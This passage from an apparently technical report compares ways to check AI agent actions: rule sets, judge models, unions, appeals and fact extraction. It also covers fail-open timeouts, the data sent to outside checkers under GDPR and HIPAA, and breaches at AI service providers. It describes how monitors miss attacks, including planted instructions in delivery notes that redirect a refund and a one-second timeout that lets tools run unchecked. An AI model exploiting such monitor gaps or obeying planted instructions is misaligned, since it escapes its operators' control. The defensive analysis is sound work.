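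Even if the checks' errors are not independent, a union misses no more than the member that misses least, and it wrongly blocks at least as much as the member that wrongly blocks most. One overly strict check can therefore make the union unusable. Yang tried NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's software for moderating chatbots, as a check on agent actions. It missed nothing in AgentTrust's 630 scenarios but stopped 98.4% of the acceptable actions, so any union that included it would stop at least that many. The same underlying model with a different prompt wrongly stopped or flagged only 3.2%.

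### AgentTrust's rules with a judge

Yang also tested a union of AgentTrust's rules and a judge, DeepSeek-V3 (an open model from December 2024). If the rules block an action, it stays blocked. Otherwise, the software runs the judge and applies the stricter of the two verdicts. The table compares the formulas with the results on the 630 scenarios.

| Checks | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
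| Rules alone | 6.4% | 2.1% |
| Judge alone | 1.7% | 3.2% |
| Union, predicted | 0.11% | 5.2% |
| Union, observed | 0.3% | 4.8% |

The predicted rate of false blocks is close to the observed rate. The observed miss rate of 0.3% is almost three times the prediction, but it represents a single miss among the 344 scenarios that should be blocked. If the rules and the judge made errors independently, the expected number of shared misses would be about 0.4, and at least one would occur about a third of the time. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that the rules and the judge tend to miss the same actions.

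AgentTrust's smaller set also had one shared miss, compared with about 0.16 expected if the checks' errors were independent. With independent errors, two shared misses across both sets would occur roughly one time in ten. This is weak evidence that the checks tend to miss the same actions, and a conclusive test would need many more dangerous actions.

Both checks read the same text, which is a better reason to expect some shared errors. For example, a judge given only an upload command has no more information about the file's contents than a pattern does.

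Two checks that examine different evidence can miss fewer violations together than they would if their errors were independent. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026), in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with rules, report results from an invoice-paying agent built for a hackathon. Out of 600 synthetic invoices that the agent should not have paid, a small model alone paid 337, code checks alone paid 174, and the two combined, with either able to block a payment, paid 29. If their errors had been independent, the combination would have paid about 98. Handschuh and colleagues took these numbers from the project's files without rerunning the test. They say such combinations work because rules check structured fields, such as the amount and the payee, while a model can notice pressure in the wording of a request.

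*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) similarly argues that, in a deliberate attack, text that persuades a language model to approve an action is unlikely to also get past a pattern matcher and a fixed classifier. This is a reason for the shop to combine the refund limit with one judge that reads the conversation, rather than use two judges that read the same conversation.

### Errors in 10,000 actions

Dangerous actions make up more than half of Yang's larger test set, but they would be rare in the shop. Suppose 1% of the agent's actions are dangerous, so that 10,000 actions include 100 dangerous and 9,900 acceptable ones. The errors below would occur at AgentTrust's rates. The figures for the appeal come from the formulas because Yang did not test an appeal.

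| Arrangement | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 6.4 | 208 |
| Judge alone | 1.7 | 317 |
| Union | 0.3 | 475 |
| Appeal | 8.0 | 7 |

Compared with the rules alone, the union prevents about six misses and adds 267 false blocks, or about 44 for each miss prevented. If each false block costs the shop $2 of staff time, preventing a miss costs about $88. That is hardly worthwhile for an $89 kettle refund, but it is worth it if the miss would have exposed the customer database. The appeal has the opposite effect, adding 1.6 misses and removing 201 false blocks. A shop could use a union for actions it can't undo and an appeal for small, recoverable payments.

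The real nuisance could be smaller, because Yang counts a warning on an acceptable action as a false block even though the action still runs. It could also be larger, because neither rate covers the 98 scenarios where the right verdict was a warning. Adding the judge removed nearly all the misses but lowered the share of correct verdicts from 95.4% to 90.5%. The totals imply that the union got about 30 to 50 of the 98 warning scenarios wrong, mostly by stopping actions that needed only a warning.

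Yang found that DeepSeek-V3 tended to flag routine but less common commands, such as copying files to a staging server, where developers try out software before release. The judge had no information about which servers were for testing. Providing it might reduce the false blocks without weakening the union.

### Asking the judge only about uncertain cases

A union can send only some of the allowed actions to the judge. In a pilot on the smaller set, Yang consulted the judge only when the rules had returned a warning or a request for review. This kept about 80% of the reduction in misses and added about 30% as many false blocks as sending every allowed action to the judge.

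| Checks, smaller set | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 5.4% | 2.3% |
| Judge consulted on uncertain cases | about 1.7% | about 4.3% |
| Judge consulted unless the rules block | 0.8% | 9.0% |

If 1% of actions were dangerous, the pilot's rates would mean about two misses and 430 false blocks per 10,000 actions, compared with one miss and 890 false blocks for the full union.

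These figures are rough, and one is hard to explain. Under Yang's definition, an acceptable action that receives a warning already counts as a false block. Asking a judge about that action therefore can't add a false block, so false blocks must have been counted differently in the pilot.

The pilot's approach also depends on the rules flagging uncertain cases. The shop's rules allow a $40 refund without a warning because it is below the $75 limit, so the judge never reviews it, even if the customer only asked about a parcel. Handschuh and colleagues recommend sending a case onward when the rules reach no decision, and advise against relying on a model's stated confidence. The shop's rules could return "undecided" for every refund within the limit, because the amount doesn't show whether the customer asked for the money. Order lookups could still run without a judge.

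### Mean delay and the slowest actions

If every action goes through a local check and a share s also goes to a remote one, the mean delay is:

```
mean delay = local time + s × remote time
```

AgentTrust's rules take about 2 milliseconds, and its judge takes about 1.6 seconds on average. If 1% of actions are dangerous, the rules would block or flag roughly 3% of all actions. In a union, nearly all the other actions have to go to the judge, so the share sent to it, s, is about 0.97 and the mean delay is about 1.6 seconds. In an appeal, only the 3% go to the judge, which reduces the mean delay to about 50 milliseconds.

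The mix of actions in a test set can hide this difference. Yang reports a median delay of 1,461 milliseconds for the union on the smaller set but 8.6 milliseconds on the larger one. The rules block just over half of the larger set, and blocked actions skip the judge, so the median falls near the boundary between the fast and slow groups. In ordinary use, where most actions are acceptable, the median would be over a second.

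Fokou's software, OpenParallax, uses four tiers, starting with fixed rules. The other three are slower.

| Tier | What decides | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Fixed rules on the type of action and its target | Usually under 1 ms |
| 1 | 37 patterns and a trained classifier, run in parallel | About 1.9 seconds |
| 2 | A separate language model, limited to 100 calls a day by default | One model call |
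| 3 | A person | Up to 300 seconds by default, then the software denies the action |

In OpenParallax, tier 0 settles most actions, and any that its rules don't cover go to tier 1. Tier 1 uses a union of patterns and a classifier, so either can block an action. But if the classifier flags an attack with less than 85% confidence, the action goes to the language model in tier 2.

Fokou tested it by submitting harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken control of the agent. The default settings blocked 98.9% of 280 attacks and produced no false positives.

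A local check can be slow. The tier 1 classifier runs on the user's own machine but takes 1.9 seconds, longer than the median call to DeepSeek in Yang's tests. Fokou attributes this to how the program loads the classifier's software and expects a planned version to take under 50 milliseconds.

With several tiers, the formula sums each tier's time multiplied by the share of actions that reach it. If 20% of actions reach tier 1, that tier adds 0.38 seconds to the mean. If one action in a thousand waits the full 300 seconds for a person, that adds 0.3 seconds. The shop could therefore gain as much from answering approval requests sooner as from using a faster classifier.

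The mean can also describe a delay that hardly anyone experiences. In *BACGUARD*, Ndebugre (2026) tested a related design that checks requests to web applications, not AI agent actions, using rules first and a language model for what remains. In a test with 300 simultaneous requests, 10% of which needed the model, the median delay was 28 milliseconds, but requests that went to the model typically took about 2 seconds. The formula gives a mean of about 230 milliseconds, although most requests were much faster and a tenth were much slower. The guard also reduced the system's capacity from 232 requests per second to 42. A shop expecting a busy sale should test its checks under load as well as one at a time.

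### Model calls and cost

BACGuard also shows how much a company can save by calling a model only when rules don't settle a case. It compares the requester's identity with the owner recorded in the application's database. A customer's request for someone else's order looks normal, but the database shows that the order belongs to another person. BACGuard calls a model to inspect responses for leaked data and to check requests for which it finds no rule.

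Ndebugre compared this design with a single model that judged every request and with several specialised models working together. The costs below are for 55 requests at Claude Haiku prices. Haiku is one of Anthropic's cheaper models.

| Design | Model calls | Cost | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first, then a model if needed | 3.9 | $0.003 | About 1 ms |
| One model | 32.7 | $0.029 | 1.39 seconds |
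| Several models | 65 | $0.067 | 2.9 seconds |

The cheapest design was also the most accurate. On the main test application, it blocked all 150 attacks and none of the 810 legitimate requests. The single model blocked 83% of the attacks and 7.9% of the legitimate requests.

Most of this advantage came from the database facts rather than from how BACGuard combined its checks. Open Policy Agent made the same decisions about requests when Ndebugre gave it the same facts. The model helped with one attack, where the request was acceptable but the response contained another user's data. Before buying a better judge, the shop should therefore make sure its rules can look up who owns each order.

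When a judge has to read a long conversation, AgentTrust can send it only the new text and a summary of its previous verdict, instead of resending the whole conversation for every action. In simulated sessions of 50 turns, this reduced the estimated amount of text sent by 87%. The simulation called no model, so it does not show whether a judge that receives a summary makes more mistakes.

### A model extracts facts and rules decide

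In the third arrangement, the model turns text into facts, and fixed rules reach the verdict by applying the policy to those facts. The shop's model could read a conversation and record whether the customer asked for a refund. A rule would then allow the refund only if the answer is yes and the amount is within the limit.

The rules here depend on the model's output, so the formulas for a union don't apply. If a rule needs five facts from the model, and each has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, about 14% of actions will have at least one wrong fact. Not every wrong fact changes the verdict, but the rules can't correct the errors that do.

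*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement against instructions planted in material the agent reads. It has two phases.

1. Before deployment, a language model drafts rules from tool descriptions, examples of normal tasks and examples of attacks. A program called a solver searches the possible combinations of facts for one that the rules would handle in a way that breaks a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. Once the solver finds none, administrators review the rules before the company deploys them.
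2. At run time, ActGov fills in a fixed set of fields for each tool call. Ordinary code supplies facts such as whether the task permits the tool. A model supplies facts that require reading, such as whether an argument came from the user or from untrusted text, and must choose from a fixed list of values. The rules then allow or deny the call.

For the kettle refund, the model might label the amount as coming from either the customer's order or a note in the delivery instructions. A rule could deny any refund whose amount came from such a note. As with VeriGuard's proofs, the solver doesn't check whether the model read the text correctly, so the rule will allow the refund if the model labels the note as part of the order.

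Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on two benchmarks of planted instructions. They developed the rules on half of the attack cases and reported results on the other half. The table shows results for two of the four agent models tested. The task success figures are for tasks without an attack.

| Benchmark and agent's model | Attacks that succeeded, no defence | With ActGov | Task success, no defence | Task success with ActGov |
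|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn, Qwen3.6-flash | 4.6% | 0.4% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| AgentDyn, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 8.6% | 0.7% | 76.7% | 60.0% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-flash | 6.9% | 0.0% | 85.7% | 71.4% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-v4-pro | 6.1% | 0.0% | 87.8% | 75.5% |

ActGov stopped nearly all the attacks but usually reduced success on ordinary tasks. On AgentDojo with DeepSeek-v4-pro, a competing system called Progent kept task success at 81.6% and let through 0.8% of attacks, so a company that could tolerate a few more attacks might prefer Progent.

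The rules also transferred badly to unfamiliar tasks. With rules developed on AgentDojo, the DeepSeek agent completed only 10% of ordinary AgentDyn tasks. With rules developed on AgentDyn, it completed 22.4% of AgentDojo tasks. No attacks succeeded in either case, but an agent that can do so little gives attackers little to exploit. If the shop added a tool for exchanging products, it would need to test the rules, and probably revise them, before customers could use the tool.

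A company can check some extracted facts before its rules use them. Handschuh and colleagues have the model supply a quotation for each fact, then use ordinary code to confirm that the quotation appears in the source. This catches invented quotations but not misread ones. If a customer writes "I don't want a refund, I want a new kettle", the model could quote "want a refund" as evidence of a refund request, and the quotation would pass the check.

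Their results suggest that the third arrangement works best when a decision depends on many facts. They asked for complete lists of matching items from 100 agreements. A model alone, at a low effort setting, got none of six lists exactly right, while rules applied to extracted facts answered all ten questions correctly. Extracting the facts cost a one-time 43.6 cents, compared with 1.2 cents per question for the model alone, so the extraction would recover its cost after about 36 questions.

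In simulated interviews, the combined system used rules to choose each question and a model to judge each answer. It reached the right decision in all 770 runs, across all interview lengths. A model that applied all the rules itself was about as accurate for up to 48 questions, but at 96 questions it was right in only 31 of 60 runs.

The extra components may not help in simple cases. In a review of five clear documents, a model alone was right in all 12 runs and cost less than half as much as this arrangement. With a small open model, requiring exact quotations reduced accuracy from 60% to 45%, because the rules rejected correct facts that the model had quoted badly. The shop's refund decisions involve only a few facts, so the shop should compare this arrangement with a plain judge on its own conversations before adopting it.

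### When a check gives no answer

Every arrangement also needs a rule for what happens when a check returns no usable verdict. This can happen when a remote judge is slow or unreachable, or returns something the software can't read. A check that fails open lets the action run without a verdict, while one that fails closed stops the action.

Suppose the judge in AgentTrust's union gives no answer for a random 1% of actions. By the formulas, failing open would add about 0.06 misses in 10,000 actions, since the rules still catch most dangerous ones, and failing closed would add about 94 false blocks. These numbers favor failing open, but they assume that missing answers are random, which may not be true. Long conversations take longer to judge, and an attacker who discovers this can extend a conversation to make a missing answer more likely. In a complete outage, failing open leaves the shop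 with only its rules, while failing closed stops every action that needs the judge.

An appeal is less exposed to this problem because its second check can only release blocked actions. If that check goes down and the original block stands, the outage adds false blocks but no misses.

Software can also fail open by accident. Handschuh and colleagues found two hackathon systems that recorded faults as approval. One recorded an unreachable model as "yes", and the other recorded an unreadable reply as "clean". They recommend recording a failed call, an unreadable reply and an uncertain judgement as different results. They also describe how a union can handle a missing verdict, either by holding the action or by falling back on the rules' verdict and recording that the model was absent. The shop could hold refunds and marketing emails but let order lookups continue under the rules.

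AgentTrust and Microsoft's Agent Control Specification (ACS) both stop an action when their own software fails, but AgentTrust returns "review" and ACS returns "deny". AgentTrust also returns "review" if its judge is unreachable or gives an unreadable answer. With AgentTrust, a manager can approve an $89 refund during the fault, if one is available. ACS needs nobody on duty, but the customer has to wait or try again.

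A system that fails closed after an error can still allow actions its rules don't cover. AgentTrust allows unmatched actions by default, and BACGuard's rules-only mode lets through requests to parts of an application it doesn't recognise. An organisation that wants to block unfamiliar actions has to change that default separately.

When a check exceeds its time limit, the system has to proceed without its verdict. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building agents, can request a verdict from an outside service before it runs a tool. It waits one second, and by default runs the tool if no verdict has arrived. The DeepSeek judge in Yang's larger test had a median time of 1.27 seconds, so under this limit more than half of its verdicts would have arrived too late to block the tool.

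An administrator can choose to block instead. That setting may cover error messages but not late answers, so the shop should test it with a deliberately slow checker and confirm that the refund doesn't go through. If the setting does cover late answers, a judge as slow as Yang's would stop most of the shop's acceptable actions too. The shop would need a judge that reliably answers within a second, even when the service is busy.

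## What an outside checker receives and the legal duties that follow

A company that uses an outside checker discloses data to it, whether or not the checker blocks any actions. In Copilot Studio, if the checking service doesn't respond within one second, the tool runs unchecked by default, but the service has already received the conversation. Microsoft documents the interface to the checking service in enough detail for a company to work out what it would disclose and to whom it would then owe legal duties.

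### What Copilot Studio sends

Copilot Studio contacts the checker each time an agent considers using a tool. The checker can be Microsoft's own security product, Defender, another company's product, or software that the customer wrote. According to Microsoft, the request includes:

- the user's latest prompt and the recent chat history
- the results of tools that the agent has already used
- the identities of the agent, the user and the tenant, which is the organisation's account in Microsoft's cloud
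- the tool that the agent wants to use, the values it would enter, and its stated reason for choosing that tool

Microsoft's developer guide includes a sample request in which an employee asks an agent to email a customer named John Doe. The agent looks up his address, then proposes an email to him with a blind copy to "hacker@evil.com". The checker receives the whole conversation, with the time of each message. In the sample response, it blocks the email because of the blind-copy address, which is in the tool's inputs. A checker with a list of permitted addresses could have blocked the email without seeing the conversation. It would need the conversation only to find out whether the employee had asked for the copy.

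The format treats the chat history, earlier tool results and the agent's reasoning as optional, but the customer can't leave them out. Microsoft says the data sharing "is not customizable" and advises organisations to turn the feature on only if they are comfortable with what it shares. Administrators can turn it on for only some groups of agents, or connect different groups to different checkers.

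### One refund check

Suppose the customer who bought the kettle writes that it arrived cracked and that hot water from it burned their hand. The agent looks up the customer's record, which includes two years of orders, one of them a wedding present that the shop sent to a friend's address. The agent then proposes the $89 refund.

Copilot Studio would send the checker two requests. The first, sent before the lookup, contains the complaint. The second, sent before the refund, contains the complaint and the result of the lookup. The table compares the second request with the information the checker would need to apply two of the shop's rules.

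| Item sent | What it contains here | Needed for the refund limit? | Needed for the scope rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest prompt and recent chat | The complaint, the burn and the request for a refund | No | The request, but not the burn |
| Earlier tool results | Name, home address, two years of orders, the friend's address | Only a manager's approval, if there is one | The kettle order and who placed it |
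| The agent's reason | "Customer was hurt by a broken kettle and wants a refund" | No | No, and it could mislead the checker |
| Tool and inputs | The refund tool, the order number and $89 | The tool and the amount | Yes |
| Identifiers | The agent, the shop's tenant, the conversation and the customer's account | No | The customer's account, to match it with the order |

The checker can apply both rules without knowing about the burn, the home address or the friend's address. The friend may never have dealt with the shop and has no reason to expect that a security company holds their address.

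These requests are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the agent's list of tools. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a provider's first task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. That inventory should include the checker. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), warns that calls to outside services can carry personal data without the user or even the organisation noticing.

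Reviewing the checker's permissions would not reveal the disclosure either. When an administrator connects CrowdStrike's security product, Microsoft's consent screen lists one permission, to sign in and read the user's profile. The administrator enables the sharing of conversations separately, by ticking a box that allows Copilot Studio to share data with a threat detection provider.

### What two checking services use and keep

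According to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, the company's product analyses only the tool's name and inputs. It also receives the prompt, chat history and other context but does not use them to reach a verdict. CrowdStrike says the user's prompt has already reached the agent's model by the time Copilot Studio contacts the CrowdStrike service.

Zenity, another security company, receives the same kinds of data but says it analyses them to decide whether to allow the action. The table compares the two companies' setup guides for Copilot Studio.

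| | CrowdStrike | Zenity |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the verdict | Tool name and inputs | Prompt, chat history, earlier tool results, identifiers, and the proposed call with its reason |
| What the service logs | Latest user message, conversation history and tool inputs, or only metadata if the customer chooses | Not stated |
| Where it runs | Two US clouds and one in the EU | Separate US and EU addresses |
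| How long it keeps the data | Not stated | Not stated |
| Whether it trains models on the data | Not stated | Not stated |

A customer would have to settle the last two rows in its contract, because a setup guide that doesn't mention training doesn't commit the company to avoiding it.

Logging is one possible reason for CrowdStrike to receive the conversation, since a security analyst might need it to investigate a blocked call. But if the customer chooses to log only metadata, Copilot Studio still sends the conversation, even though CrowdStrike then uses it for neither the verdict nor the log. The customer can also run the product without any detection rules, in which case it records activity and blocks nothing.

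### Whether the check needs the data

Article 5 of the GDPR, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. The regulation counts transmitting, recording and storing data as processing, so the duty covers information that the checker receives but never analyses. It can also apply to a shop outside the EU that offers goods to people in the EU.

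The AEPD applies this test to each operation separately. In its example, an agent that answers email does not need the recipient's name to check a draft's grammar. It needs the name to send the message, but does not need to analyse the text for that step. By the same reasoning, a check on the refund limit needs only the amount and any approval, even though the agent needed the whole record to handle the complaint.

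The shop also needs a legal ground for sending the data. The AEPD accepts that security measures in an agent system can rest on the organisation's legitimate interest, provided they really serve security and are necessary and proportionate. So the shop might not need each customer's consent to have an outside service check refunds, but it couldn't rely on that ground for data the check doesn't need.

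Information about the burned hand is health data, which Article 9 prohibits processing unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions, but there is one for data that a company needs to handle a legal claim. The shop could probably use that exception to deal with the customer's injury complaint, but it would have more trouble using it to justify telling a security company about the injury so that the company can compare $89 with $75.

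Customers have a right to know who receives their data. The AEPD says that if an agent system adds recipients, the organisation must tell people who those recipients are and how long they store the data. The shop would need to add the checker to its privacy notice and records of processing. It may also need a data protection impact assessment, depending on the risk. A few injury complaints might not make one necessary for a shop that sells kettles, but a clinic whose agent routinely discusses symptoms would almost certainly need one.

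### The contract with the checker

Under the AEPD's analysis, an outside service that receives personal data as part of an organisation's own processing is normally a processor, which means it may use the data only on the organisation's behalf. In Article 28, the European Parliament and Council allow an organisation to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and require a written contract. Among other things, the contract must oblige the processor to:

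- follow the organisation's documented instructions, including on transfers abroad
- keep the data confidential and secure
- help the organisation answer people's requests about their data
- delete or return the data when the service ends
- allow audits

Ticking the data-sharing box in Copilot Studio starts the data flow but doesn't create this contract. Microsoft leaves it to the customer to make sure the provider and its terms comply with the law.

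The contract also has to cover companies further along the chain. If the checker sends each conversation to a judge model that it rents from an AI company, that company is another processor. The checker needs the shop's written authorisation to use the AI company and must bind it to the same data protection duties. If the AI company fails in those duties, the checker remains fully liable to the shop. The shop can't assess this arrangement unless it knows which model the checker uses and who runs it. In a January 2026 report on emerging technology, the UK regulator, the ICO, lists the difficulty of telling controllers from processors in such chains among the new risks of AI agents. Inside Privacy notes that the report is not formal guidance.

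A checker could most easily exceed its role by using the shop's data for training. Real conversations could help a security company improve its detectors, but if it decides on its own to use the data this way, it counts as a controller for that use under Article 28 and needs its own legal ground. The AEPD says such additional uses can be lawful, but expects the organisation, here the shop, to find out about them and control them. It also warns that online services often change their terms unilaterally, so the shop would have to check them again after signing up.

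Ireland's Data Protection Commission has taken a firmer position on private messages. In its *statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools and AI model training* (2026), published on 4 December, it says that training AI models on private communications does not comply with the GDPR. Several technology companies that had planned to train on messages their agents could read have now committed not to. The statement isn't about checking services, but a service that checks an email agent would receive much the same material, including messages from people who don't know that an agent is reading them. A company that buys such a service would be wise to have the contract prohibit training on that material.

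### Security duties and transfers abroad

Article 32 requires both the shop and the checker to protect the data in proportion to the risk, for example with encryption and regular tests of their safeguards. Copilot Studio authenticates itself to the checker without a stored password that an attacker could steal. This protects the connection, but the checker must be able to read the request, and once it receives the data, their safety depends on the checker's own systems.

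If someone breaks into those systems, the checker must tell the shop without undue delay. The shop may then have to notify the regulator, and will need to know whose data the checker held and what kinds. That will be difficult if the shop never recorded what Copilot Studio was sending to the checker.

Microsoft warns that a provider may process and store data outside the customer's region. For a shop in the EU, sending data to a US service is an international transfer. Chapter V of the GDPR generally permits this only if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects data adequately, or if the two companies have adopted safeguards such as the Commission's standard contractual clauses. The exceptions are narrow and suit occasional transfers better than a request before every tool call.

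Choosing an EU address for CrowdStrike or Zenity helps but doesn't rule out a transfer, because access by the provider's engineers from another country can also count as one. The contract should therefore specify where the servers are, who can read the data, and from where. Where an organisation can't arrange the safeguards that Chapter V requires, the AEPD tells it to consider redesigning the agent or choosing a different system.

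Some of these rules may change. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), on 21 October the member states agreed their position on simplifying data protection and cyber reporting rules. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, they want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing details such as names with codes). Such standards could affect a checker that receives customer codes instead of names. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, so for now the shop should assume that a code it can trace back to a customer is personal data.

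### Health data in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but a federal law called HIPAA sets strict rules for how healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors handle medical information. HIPAA doesn't cover an online shop, so it doesn't protect the information about the customer's burned hand, which is health data under the GDPR.

Suppose a clinic uses an agent to book appointments, and patients tell it their symptoms. An outside company that creates, receives, stores or transmits patient information for the clinic is a business associate. A checker that receives the whole conversation is therefore a business associate, even if it analyses only the name of the booking tool. The clinic must sign a business associate agreement with the checker before sending it any patient information. Under the agreement, the checker may use the information only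 in permitted ways, must report breaches, and must hold its subcontractors to the same restrictions. When the contract ends, it must return or destroy the information if feasible.

HIPAA also has its own data minimisation rule, which, with some exceptions, requires the clinic to make reasonable efforts to disclose only the minimum necessary for the purpose. One exception lets doctors share full records with each other for treatment, but a compliance check on a booking isn't treatment. A signed agreement therefore doesn't entitle the clinic to send everything. If the check only confirms that the appointment is with an approved department, the clinic would struggle to justify sending the patient's description of their symptoms.

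### Verdict logs

A verdict can include the information that caused it. In Microsoft's sample response, the reason mentions a noncompliant address in the BCC field, and the diagnostic details include the address itself. If the checker blocked the kettle refund, it might record that a customer with a burned hand had asked for more than the limit. Anyone who could read the log of blocked actions would then learn about the injury, even without access to the conversation.

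Several organisations may keep copies of the conversation. The shop has its own trace, and CrowdStrike logs the conversation unless the customer chooses to log only metadata. Copilot Studio creates an audit log of each exchange with the checker, which administrators can use to find vulnerable agents and assess the checker's performance. Because each request repeats the recent chat, a complaint at the start of a conversation with three tool calls could appear in the checker's log three times.

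The AEPD recommends a "no log" policy for components that serve several purposes. The component records where a request came from and what type it was, but not its content. The organisation keeps the content in its own log for each purpose. Copilot Studio's format would allow this, because each request has a conversation number and a response can include a numeric reason code without an explanation. The checker could record that it blocked a call in a certain conversation under code 112, and the shop's staff could look up the rest in their own trace.

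The disadvantage is that the checker's analysts can't investigate without the shop's help. They would find it harder to recognise the same attack against several customers, or to work out why their product keeps blocking harmless refunds. As a compromise, the checker could keep the content of blocked calls for a short time and discard the content of allowed ones, since most calls are acceptable and won't need review.

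The GDPR sets no fixed retention period, but it requires the shop to delete or anonymize personal data once the data is no longer needed for its purpose. For a blocked refund, that might be when staff have reviewed the case and the customer can no longer dispute it. After an order lookup passes the check, the checker has little reason to keep anything beyond the verdict.

People may also have rights over the data in the checker's logs. The AEPD notes that prompts can be subject to access requests, so a customer may be entitled to see what the checker holds. If the customer asks for erasure, the shop has to make sure that the checker deletes its copies too, unless a legal exception applies. Copilot Studio could even send the checker new copies after the request, because if the agent proposes another tool call, the next message to the checker will include the recent chat. Rules such as C-Trace's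 would not detect this, because they test the events in an agent's own trace, and the platform sends the message rather than the agent.

Many Copilot Studio agents serve a company's own employees. Since each request can identify the user, the checker's log can show what each employee asked and when. The AEPD warns about this kind of profiling and suggests limiting what logs collect, replacing names with codes and setting expiry dates. An employer that bought the service to stop data leaks would need a separate justification for using its logs to assess staff.

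### When the check needs a fuller record

Sending more data lets the checker make some judgements that would otherwise be impossible. Microsoft (2026) argues that an attacker can influence how an agent plans its actions while every action stays within the agent's permissions, so traditional controls have difficulty detecting the attack. A check of only the tool name and inputs would also pass the unrequested $40 refund.

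The tests by Yang and colleagues and by Kang and colleagues support this argument, since judges missed far more violations when they couldn't see tool results and stopped legitimate changes when they couldn't see the conversation. The GDPR also gives it some legal support, because it requires data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited. If the shop asked a judge to apply the scope rule without the customer's messages, it would be making decisions about customers based on inadequate information.

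Sending data to an outside checker can break the same rules that the check enforces. Suppose a shop uses an outside checker to stop leaks of health data, and its agent drafts an email to the courier that mentions a customer's burned hand. The checker has to receive the sentence about the injury before it can block it. That disclosure can be lawful if the shop has a proper contract and an exception that covers health data. Without them, the disclosure to the checker is improper, even if the check keeps the information from the courier.

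The disclosures also happen far more often than the leaks, because most requests the checker receives concern acceptable actions. A regulator weighing whether the check is proportionate would have to consider all the customers affected by these disclosures, not only the few cases where the check might have prevented harm.

Regulators haven't told companies to avoid monitoring for this reason. The ICO's examples of poorly implemented agents include those that nobody can monitor or stop and those that share information without control. The AEPD's guidance tells organisations to minimise data but also recommends automatic monitoring, including the use of agents to watch other agents. To satisfy either regulator, an organisation therefore has to both monitor its agents and protect the data they handle.

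How much data the shop can justify sending depends on which rule the outside service applies. The shop has a weak case for sending anything to check the refund limit, because its own software can compare $89 with $75. It has a reasonable case for sending the customer's messages and the kettle order details to check the scope rule. It has no good reason to include the friend's address, but Copilot Studio would send that too if the shop's lookup tool returned it.

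## Security risks of outside checkers and ways to send them less

Attackers can still break into a checking company whose contract obliges it to protect the shop's data. In 2026, they broke into several companies that run, route or log language model requests for other businesses. Most of these companies didn't sell checks on agent actions, but like a checker, they held conversations and the keys that connect one company's software to another's.

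### Conversations from many customers in one place

A thief who breaks into the shop's checker may get more conversations than one who breaks into the shop's own systems, because the checker may hold those of all its customers.

Something similar happened at Fireworks AI, which runs open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download) for other companies. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, sent Fireworks transcripts of its customers' AI chats for a model to classify, much as a judge model would. According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), attackers obtained some of these transcripts, affecting fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Fireworks had promised by contract to keep no data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some, according to KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026).

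The attackers reached Fireworks' machines on 24 October through a cloud company that ran them. On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion about a stolen dataset that turned out to contain only test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there the day after, but neither step could recover what the attackers had already copied. On 6 November, Fireworks warned that the attackers might also have customer data, and Notion wrote to the affected customers on 9 November. If the shop's checker suffered a similar breach, the shop would depend on the checker to find out what to tell its own customers.

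Notion had limited the damage by sending less data. The transcripts contained no tool results, and for the vast majority of affected workspaces, nothing outside the text showed who had written a chat or where. But people had pasted secrets into the chats, and Notion told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had entered. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) describes Notion's later report that the breach had exposed keys to other companies' services.

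A checker may also pass conversations to companies its customers have never heard of, for example if it rents its judge model. The security company Dragos tested what happens to prompts in such chains. Its researchers put unique bait into two million prompts and found breaches at three providers (Moore, *Three breaches, endless leaks*, 2026). The bait included passwords and cloud keys that existed nowhere else, so anyone who used one must have obtained it from a prompt (KIberblick, *Dragos*, 2026). None of the three providers knew about the intruders until Dragos contacted them, although the earliest break-in dated from mid-July. Intermediaries had also read prompts and passed them to other companies.

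Some of these leaks involved requests marked for zero data retention, a setting that tells a provider not to keep the prompt. The setting can't stop an intruder from reading prompts as they arrive, and Dragos found that some providers ignored it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many model providers, dropped three of them and withdrew the no-retention label from 125 endpoints.

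The test can't measure what share of prompts leak, because a thief who reads a prompt without using the bait leaves no sign. But the shop could easily use it to monitor its own checker, by putting a unique, worthless password in a few invented conversations and setting an alert for any attempt to use the password.

### Keys and software updates

Some checkers also hold keys to their customers' other services. For instance, a gateway that forwards requests to a language model needs a key to that model.

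Braintrust, whose software logs and evaluates AI output, stored such keys for its customers. In May 2026 it discovered a break-in. Security Affairs' *Braintrust security incident raises concerns over AI supply chain risks* quotes the company's notice, in which Braintrust confirmed "unauthorized access to one of our AWS accounts" and advised all customers to replace their model keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the attackers probably gained access to those keys through the account. At least one customer was affected, and three others had noticed suspicious jumps in their AI usage. Braintrust had not found wider exposure, but its investigation was still under way.

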